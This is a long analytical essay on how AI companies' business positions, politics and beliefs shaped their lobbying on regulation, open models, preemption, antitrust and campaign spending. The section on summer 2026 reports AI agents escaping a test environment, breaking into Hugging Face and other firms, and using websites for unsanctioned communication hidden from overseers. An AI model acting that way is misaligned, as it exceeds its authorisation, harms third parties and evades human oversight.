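Lehane's main argument matches Kennard's point about rivals that a rule does not cover. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI had no Chinese competitor of that quality in May 2023, so its business did change before its request did.

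The cause is hard to identify because DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. Lehane opened his letter with a quotation from Trump's executive order on AI. Axios (2025) described top AI companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to seeking policies that would help them grow and beat China. According to Abiri, Google made much the same argument about global competition in its response to the consultation, although most of its income came from advertising. Because a standalone developer and a diversified one shifted together just after an election, political circumstance explains the change better than either company's business does.

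OpenAI had also changed its policy staff. Lehane, a former political strategist, joined in 2024, after Altman had proposed licensing. A profile in the Brunswick Review (2025) gives "Think big, act big, build big" as his approach to winning the AI race.

OpenAI's position had partly changed before both DeepSeek's R1 and the election, since it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. But it still argued then that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Between August 2024 and March 2025, it dropped the idea that the federal rules should be binding. Stronger competition, a new president and a new policy chief could each explain that shift, and the timing is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

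### The return to mandatory rules

Lehane (2026) reversed the 2025 position on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. The rules would cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups and small developers. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests.

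A gate before deployment may differ considerably from the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, though the two sound similar. A licensing agency can stop a company from releasing its model. Lehane asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but didn't specify who would decide whether a model met them. If the developer decides, the gate is closer to OpenAI's existing practice than to a licence.

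OpenAI's growth does little to explain its support. The company could now easily afford to comply, but it would gain little because small developers are exempt, so the structural explanation predicts that it would be nearly indifferent.

Foreign competition makes the reversal harder to explain. In 2025 Lehane had used DeepSeek as an argument against burdening American companies, and that argument should have been stronger by September 2026, when Chinese developers were a bigger commercial threat. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the July 2026 release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as the arrival of another credible supplier at existing prices, and notes that some American firms had moved work to Chinese models to save money.

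The planned share sale is the most plausible business motive. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike uncertainty about what the law will require, and a company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers has reason to look responsible. This motive would fade after the sale, so if a company then lost interest in regulation, that would suggest the sale had been behind its support.

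Some explanations for the 2025 turn do not work for this one. Lehane wrote both documents, so new policy staff cannot explain the difference between them. OpenAI was not simply following the White House either, since Trump was president both times and dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in the same month that OpenAI asked for binding rules.

OpenAI says it changed its mind. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen." OpenAI knows more than outsiders about what its models can do, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently called for "extreme caution". If that account is right, OpenAI changed its beliefs in response to evidence, which the conviction explanation should allow for.

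The July intrusion into Hugging Face may have sped up the change but cannot have started it, because OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* already supported transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) by 23 June 2026. Public hostility was also growing before the intrusion. In April, Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026) described Lehane asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric as some of them faced personal attacks. A company that expects voters to demand regulation may prefer to help write it, whatever its leaders believe.

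OpenAI also risked little. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the company named no federal bill when it called for mandatory federal rules. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, and Newsom signed two of them that day. One, SB 813, sets up a system for approving independent assessors but does not itself make developers hire them. The other, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", though the company had not registered support before the bill passed.

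Within a week after Lehane's post, Altman made the position less clear by arguing that AI companies would pace their technology safely without regulation. OpenAI's return to supporting mandatory rules is mostly a change in its stated position until it backs a specific federal bill that could delay one of its own models.

### Why developers open or close their models

OpenAI's views on open models have changed as well. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. Observers noticed that the secrecy began around the time the models became commercially useful. However, OpenAI announced the staged release in February 2019, a month before it announced its for-profit arm, though it was presumably already planning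 that arm.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the decision to open a model as a trade-off. A company that opens a model can use outsiders' improvements in its other products, while a company that keeps the model closed can charge for access straight away. A small company has few products to improve and needs the money, so it stays closed. A very large company has so many resources of its own that outside help adds little. On this account, companies in between should be the most open.

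Habibi also compared major releases on a widely used benchmark. For each 10 points (out of 100) by which a model beat the best existing open model, its developer was 10–11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to open a model of similar quality. These are correlations in a young market, but they support the idea that developers are more willing to share a model when they have less of a lead to protect.

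Habibi's model implies that a developer far ahead of its open rivals may gain from slowing them down. He connects this motive to large companies' calls in 2023 for rules on open releases. The motive weakens as the developer's lead shrinks.

OpenAI's record fits this pattern well. In 2023, with a large lead, it kept its best models closed and proposed licensing. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. In a March 2025 letter, Lehane called choosing between open and closed models "a false choice" and argued that America needed both. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 and joined the open letter against restrictions on open models in July 2026. In September, Lehane warned Congress against letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name."

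OpenAI's competitive position changed first, then its stance, and then it released the new products. This case is the best evidence in OpenAI's history for the structural explanation, though it concerns a narrower issue than regulation as a whole. But Anthropic faced the same open competitors and neither released open-weight models nor signed the letter, so something other than the shrinking lead must explain the difference.

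*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how developers keep customers. In its analysis, an established developer supplies a foundation model to a company that adapts it for its own users, and a competitor arrives later. Publishing technical material makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but the customer can reuse some of that material when it switches to the competitor. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience that is useful only with the first model.

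How open the developer should be depends on how much that experience is worth:

- If it is worth little, the customer will leave anyway. The developer opens fully, which encourages use, and charges a high fee while it can.
- If it is worth more, the developer can keep the customer by publishing less. The fee stays high.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer builds up experience quickly. It can then afford to open up again, though not completely.

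Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. A developer in the second or third situation would lose from a law that forced it to publish everything, so it would likely lobby against one. The transparency laws at issue in the United States mostly require developers to publish safety plans rather than the technical material that helps customers switch, so they pose little threat of this kind.

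Regulation can also influence how open a company's models are. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how an official definition of "open source" affects the degree of openness developers choose, which can fall short of that definition. If a law exempts open-source models, a developer may make a model more open to qualify. An analyst who then sees the developer supporting the exemption might conclude that it does so because its model is open, even though it opened the model to get the exemption.

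### Meta after Llama

Björkegren recounts that Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023 for approved researchers only. When someone leaked the weights a week later, Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence with limits that protected Meta from its competitors. According to Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, companies with more than 700 million users could not use Llama 2 freely, and nobody could train competing language models on its output.

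Foster argued that Meta was open because it treated advanced AI as a tool for its other business, whereas OpenAI's business was the leading model itself. Zuckerberg had argued that open software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's improvements into its products. Foster expected this kind of openness to last because companies had enduring commercial reasons for it.

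Seven months later, in April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark through its own apps and a paid service for developers, without publishing the weights. Xu and colleagues mention this switch as a reason to study openness as a business strategy, but their model describes Meta poorly because it assumes that the developer charges for its AI, and Meta had given Llama away.

Meta continued to support open models after launching Muse Spark that spring, though its support should have weakened somewhat if its lobbying followed its releases. Three and a half months after the launch, it backed the July letter against restrictions on open-weight models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to such models, as Hindustan Times reported.

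The structural explanation can account for this in two ways. Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising, so closing one model barely changed how it makes money. It may also have been preparing Muse Glimmer when it backed the letter, and so had a product to defend. The second account is reasonable, but it means that an outsider who knew only Meta's public release policy in July would have made the wrong prediction.

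Several other things changed around the same time. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the safety risks of superintelligence. By then, Meta had put new people in charge of its AI work after Llama 4 disappointed many developers. The Trump administration's AI plan, released that month, encouraged open-weight models, so defending them in Washington carried little political risk, at least for an American company.

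Zuckerberg's warning came about nine months before Muse Spark, so a change of belief could have led to the closed release. The warning could equally have been an early justification for a commercial decision. Neither explains why Meta's lobbying stayed the same. Most likely, it stayed the same because defending open models had almost no downside for Meta and preserved its freedom to release open or closed models.

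A bill that restricted only open models would be a better test of whether Meta's lobbying changes with its business than the letter was. Before April 2026, such a bill would have hurt Meta more than any other American developer. Now Meta could comply and still sell its best model.

### The summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the whole industry faced a series of incidents. If companies in different economic positions responded in the same way, something other than those positions probably drove their response.

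In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, according to Infobae. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during security tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September. The Business Times, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 websites for unsanctioned communication and had turned a German website into a message board for other agents. It said OpenAI officials had known about the message board for weeks.

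Three days after Lehane's 9 September call for mandatory regulation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry cooperation on the pace of development, and international agreements. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, reported that Zuckerberg instead implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns.

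Economic position could explain part of this split. A slowdown that applied to every developer would cost OpenAI and Anthropic income from new models, but it would also save them money on training and protect their lead. Meta was trying to catch up, which a slowdown would make harder. But xAI was also trying to catch up, and Musk endorsed the essay. As with SB 1047, his long-standing fear of AI is a more natural explanation than his company's interests, although his three-word endorsement did not commit him to anything.

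The companies also started from different positions. Anthropic had supported binding safety laws for at least a year, so its call for regulation was no surprise, but its emphasis on slowing down was new. OpenAI's position had changed much more since March 2025. But Lehane's post had already proposed international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, so Altman's agreement with Amodei was a smaller change than it may have looked.

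The comparison is weaker because the incidents did not affect all companies equally. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that had broken into other organisations. They were also the two companies preparing to sell shares, and the Federal Trade Commission sent both formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, as Infobae reported. Each of these facts would have given both companies reason to sound cautious.

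Google would be the most useful company to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic, since it competes at the frontier but earns most of its money from advertising and had no upcoming share sale. Strong support from Google for binding limits on the pace of development would suggest that the incidents had changed minds across the industry. Opposition would be more consistent with OpenAI and Anthropic having responded to pressures specific to them.

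Joint lobbying is lawful, but some of what Amodei proposed also goes beyond it, and competitors that agree among themselves to delay products could face an antitrust case. OpenAI lobbied that quarter for antitrust protection for rivals that share information, which is consistent with a sincere wish to cooperate on safety but also with wanting some relief from an expensive race.

### The White House accord

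On 29 September, the companies all signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The signatories included standalone and diversified companies, open and closed developers, and a chipmaker. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown.

Political circumstance explains the companies' unanimity on the accord better than economic position does. The president asked for the accord, and each company wanted something from his administration, such as export licences or permission to release a model. Conviction is a poor explanation, because the executives had disagreed in public that same month.

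The accord also required little of its signatories. It set no limit on the pace of development, and several of them already had internal controls of some kind. The companies' unanimity therefore isn't evidence against the structural explanation.

A company that wanted mandatory rules might sign the accord as a step towards a law, while one that hoped to avoid them might sign it as a substitute. Lehane had written three weeks earlier that voluntary standards should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them. OpenAI can show that it meant this by continuing to press Congress for a binding law after signing. Any signatory that cites the accord as a reason to drop such a law will show that it hoped to avoid mandatory rules.

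## Federal preemption and campaign money

A developer that sells across the United States would usually save money if one federal law replaced the states' separate ones, so rival developers have more reason to lobby together on preemption than on any other issue. Several did so through trade associations and jointly funded campaigns. But Anthropic opposed the first major attempt at preemption, and in 2026 it funded one side of an election fight while OpenAI's president helped fund the other.

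### From a moratorium to a federal floor

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The institute's donors include Google and Amazon, though it does not publish a full list. A year later, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote.

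The provision had to concern the budget to pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband grants. A state that accepted any of the $500 million in new grants and kept regulating AI would have risked losing its share of a $42.5 billion fund.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a milder, five-year version with Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

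The White House tried again that December to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Lawmakers on the defence committees resisted, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and the attempt failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the federal broadband money.

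In 2026, proposals in Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bills. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
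|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium | AI laws in general, for ten years | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Safety plans, incident reports and independent review |
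| November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar duties, plus disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models |

None of these has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte and Trahan had split most of the June draft into 11 bills. A committee had approved all 11, but none had reached a vote of the full House. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing. Trahan's office said the act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones.

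Meanwhile, the administration pressured individual states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, which would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department and xAI sued over a 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. Musk had endorsed California's SB 1047, but that evidently did not commit his company, xAI, to supporting state regulation in general.

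The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may now advance her revision without Obernolte, who has not signed on to it. The revision calls for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats are still four votes short of the 60 they would normally need in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Democrats also took full control of government in six more states, so the number of state laws may well grow while Congress debates.

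### What each company asked for

The companies put their requests in writing in March 2025, when the administration invited comments on its AI plan. The quotations below come from Obsolete's account of the submissions.

| Organisation | Request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Google | Preemption, with "a unified national framework for frontier AI models" |
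| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development" |
| Amazon | No explicit request, but a complaint about a "growing patchwork" |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | No mention of preemption |
| TechNet (trade association) | A moratorium on state laws about frontier models "until national standards are adopted" |

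Four organisations asked for preemption, but their requests differed slightly in scope or in what would follow. We would expect closer wording if they had worked from a shared draft, and a common interest in avoiding state laws explains the overlap well enough. TechNet's request is different because it is by definition a joint one, made for members that include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. It also came closest to what Republicans later proposed.

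Microsoft was publicly silent on the moratorium, but Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium on state laws. In a New York Times article, Dario Amodei expressed sympathy for companies that wanted simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a plan for federal action it would produce "the worst of both worlds", because the states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. Amodei wanted a federal plan before the states lost their powers, whereas TechNet wanted to freeze state laws until national standards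 arrived.

Anthropic has kept to that condition. The group that it gives election money to opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. Press reports that describe the group as simply opposed to preemption leave out that qualification. In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing, which goes beyond the administration's new voluntary review system (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

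Anthropic sells in every state and would save as much paperwork from preemption as OpenAI would, so the structural explanation does not easily account for its opposition. A plausible commercial motive is that Anthropic expected any federal rule from that Congress to be weak, which would have left state laws as the only way to hold its rivals to practices it already followed. But Amodei's stated reason, that preemption would leave a dangerous technology unregulated, is at least as good an explanation.

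### One rule or fewer rules

A federal rule can save a company work by being uniform, so that the company deals with fewer governments, or by being weak, so that the company has to do little to comply. One of these savings can be far larger than the other.

Suppose ten states have AI safety laws. All ten require a safety plan, which a developer can prepare once for $5 million and reuse in each state. One state also requires an audit that costs $3 million. Handling each government's forms and deadlines costs $0.2 million. The table shows what the developer would pay, in millions of dollars, under different federal laws.

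| Federal law | Plan | Audit | Forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Uniform rule that includes the audit | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Floor without the audit; the strictest state keeps its law | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Uniform rule without the audit | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uniformity alone saves the developer $1.8 million, and a moratorium saves it $10 million. A company that mainly dislikes the duplication should be happy with a strict federal rule and fairly happy with a federal floor. If a company supports the moratorium but opposes both the strict rule and the floor, it objects to the duties themselves. The moratorium saves less for a developer that would write a safety plan anyway.

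The example assumes that one plan can satisfy every state. If state laws contradicted one another, uniformity would be worth far more, because a company might have to build a different product for each state or leave some states. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of such contradictions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills contained 57 different definitions of AI. These differences create work for lawyers, but a company can usually follow the broadest definition.

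Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave a better example when he pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But these are online safety laws, so they provide little evidence about the cost of publishing safety plans for frontier models in several states. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules hit smaller businesses hardest. This is consistent with Macedoni and Weinberger's model when laws cover small businesses, but the main frontier safety laws exempt them.

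CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. This is CCIA's best-known figure, but it does not measure duplication either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, for which CCIA used its own assumptions.

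The essay *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that much of the industry would rather have no rules than uniform ones. It reasons that if companies had believed state laws were a grave threat, they would have offered to accept substantial federal rules in return for preemption. Instead, many backed a moratorium that included no federal rules in return. The essay compares this with a privacy bill that a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022. The bill would have overridden state privacy laws, as technology companies had long requested, but they objected because it exempted some older state laws and let individuals sue. Advertisers opposed its limits on collecting data. The bill never reached a vote of the full House.

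A company might also refuse a trade because it expects a better offer later, which was reasonable in early 2025. OpenAI has since accepted this kind of trade in principle. On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI supported Obernolte and Trahan's framework and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. "Whatever we can get through," he added, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Neither proposal had much chance of passing before the end of the year, so OpenAI risked little by supporting them. Trahan's revision will be a better test of that support, because OpenAI would have to accept federal duties and still face stricter laws in some states.

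### Joint campaigns

Companies were coordinating their lobbying in Washington before preemption became the main issue. In 2024, Politico described a "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta to calm lawmakers' fears about advanced AI. Nvidia, smaller AI companies, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte told Politico that requiring licences for frontier AI would be "the wrong path".

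Most of the campaign's members gained from open-weight models, so they had their own commercial reasons to oppose licensing. OpenAI, which had asked for licensing a year earlier, is not on Politico's list. The campaign is therefore evidence for both coordination and the structural explanation, because companies worked together but their businesses largely determined which ones joined. "Loosely coordinated" is a reporter's description and could mean a shared strategy or little more than lobbyists keeping one another informed.

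It is less clear who started the moratorium. A political consultant who advised its opponents told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by technology companies that already faced AI bills in several states. A lobbyist instead called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, not the biggest companies. According to the lobbyist, the larger companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it directly would look greedy, so they worked through associations. Both sources were anonymous. Although they disagree about who started the moratorium, both accounts are consistent with the big companies preferring not to take public responsibility for it.

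Some of the groups that campaigned for the moratorium looked like broad coalitions but had narrower backing. American Edge, which told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium, had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta.

CCIA has promoted a federal law and opposed state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning that the bill would create a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. It is unclear from the letter how many of CCIA's members cared about the Connecticut bill.

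### Permission to cooperate

Some cooperation between AI developers could break antitrust law. If OpenAI warns Google about a security flaw, neither company has to change its prices. But if the two agree to hold back their next models, they are restricting output, which courts treat much more severely. Such an agreement can also be profitable. In Kennard's two-firm model, both firms would earn more if they agreed to produce less.

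Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust law is unclear enough to prevent useful cooperation on AI security. Its main example is distillation by Chinese developers. Each American company sees only part of an attempt to copy its models, so the companies would need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

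On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to protect such cooperation. The bill covers risks such as theft of models by China, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer oversee or switch off. Companies could share information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to a delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop them.

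The Just Security article, whose writers helped shape the bill, calls abuse highly unlikely. Its argument is persuasive for sharing technical warnings but less so for delays, because a company could sincerely think a delay was safer and also welcome the extra income from its existing model. A court applying a requirement to act "exclusively" for safety would have to try to separate the two motives.

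*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported that other current and former officials argued that companies did not need an exemption for legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern.

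Developers have given different accounts of the antitrust relief they want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could work together on safety standards, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Yet OpenAI's lobbying filing for that quarter listed antitrust protection as a subject. The filing does not record what OpenAI asked for, so the company may have wanted clearer law without thinking that its current talks required it. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

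Lehane also said that OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors, on safety, which affects all three companies' products. His account makes it harder to argue that the developers are too hostile to one another to act together. According to most reporters, two of the three were at the same time on opposite sides of the most expensive AI campaign in American politics.

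### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, are both networks of committees. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. The table compares the two networks using post-election figures from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, and donation records from Scripps News and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

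| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm ($50 million together); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million) |
| Aim | A light national standard in place of state laws | Stricter oversight, and no freeze on state laws without federal safeguards |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
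| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

Public First's spending figure comes from the group itself. If it is right, the side that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future despite raising less. That would contradict Brendan Steinhauser's claim that all of the money is against regulation, at least for the two largest AI networks.

The totals change when they include the donors' other political spending. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But rich donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and many other subjects, so not all of this should be counted as money against AI regulation. Musk, for example, had just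 endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

Meta set up its own committees instead of relying on Leading the Future. Lau and colleagues reported in 2025 that the company had pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to the American Technology Excellence Project, which backs candidates for state office across the country. A second committee supports Californian candidates who favor AI innovation over strict regulation. State races are a sensible target for a company that wants to prevent state laws. Running its own committees lets Meta choose the candidates, but it also means that opponents of strict rules did not pool all their money.

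### The Bores primary

The two networks fought most openly over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first announced target and said in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

Groups opposing Bores spent more at first. By late February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 for him, according to Quartz. By the end, spending had reached $8 million against him and $15 million for him. The cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen launched a separate committee that spent nearly $2 million for Bores. Bores lost the primary on 23 June.

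These totals are uncertain. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public used federal filings to put the two networks' combined spending at just over $15 million. Late spending may explain part of the $8 million difference, and the groups may also count staff and other costs classified differently in the filings.

The result does not establish whether Leading the Future's money defeated Bores or was wasted. Bores's side had nearly twice as much money and lost, but an attack may do more damage per dollar than praise does good. He might also have lost anyway in a crowded field. Michigan Public's reporter thought before the vote that the advertisements had mainly made him better known. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

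The campaign had clearer effects on Leading the Future itself. The New York Times reported in September that many OpenAI employees had objected to Brockman's role and that he had backed out of giving the group another $25 million. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. A new committee, Guardrails Alliance, had formed in June to oppose the group.

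### What the win rates measure

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. Many of Leading the Future's candidates would have won without its money, so its higher win rate is not evidence that it spent that money better.

If a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in difficult races, each with a 30% chance, it should expect about 41 winners (38.8 plus 2.4) even if its money changes no votes. A group that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect 8.5 winners, and will get ten or more by luck alone almost a third of the time. These odds are invented, but they show that both networks could have achieved their records even if their spending had no effect.

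In the general election, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in what looked like safe seats, as Miller and colleagues found. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The losers included Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana. Its most surprising defeat was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of how much the network spent on her range from $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because they count different committees.

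The Democratic wave makes the losses hard to interpret too, because Republicans who received no AI money also lost. Public First's successes included two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, but both were Democrats in a very good year for their party. Primaries separate the effect of money from the national mood somewhat better. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won hers with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee, but one close race is weak evidence.

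Donors may not mind backing candidates who would have won anyway, because they may want access. Opponents of regulation also need fewer allies than supporters do, since a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. But access does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

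A group can also influence legislators it never spends money on, if they fear becoming its next target. In February, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Quartz that fear of such attacks might deter some policymakers from supporting regulation. After the election, he told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. An exit poll found that two thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good.

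### Company money and personal money

The donations are more direct evidence of Anthropic's stance than of OpenAI's, though reporters often describe the two networks as proxies for the companies. Anthropic gave its own money to Public First. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave theirs in a personal capacity, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI but also in many other companies that would gain from lighter rules.

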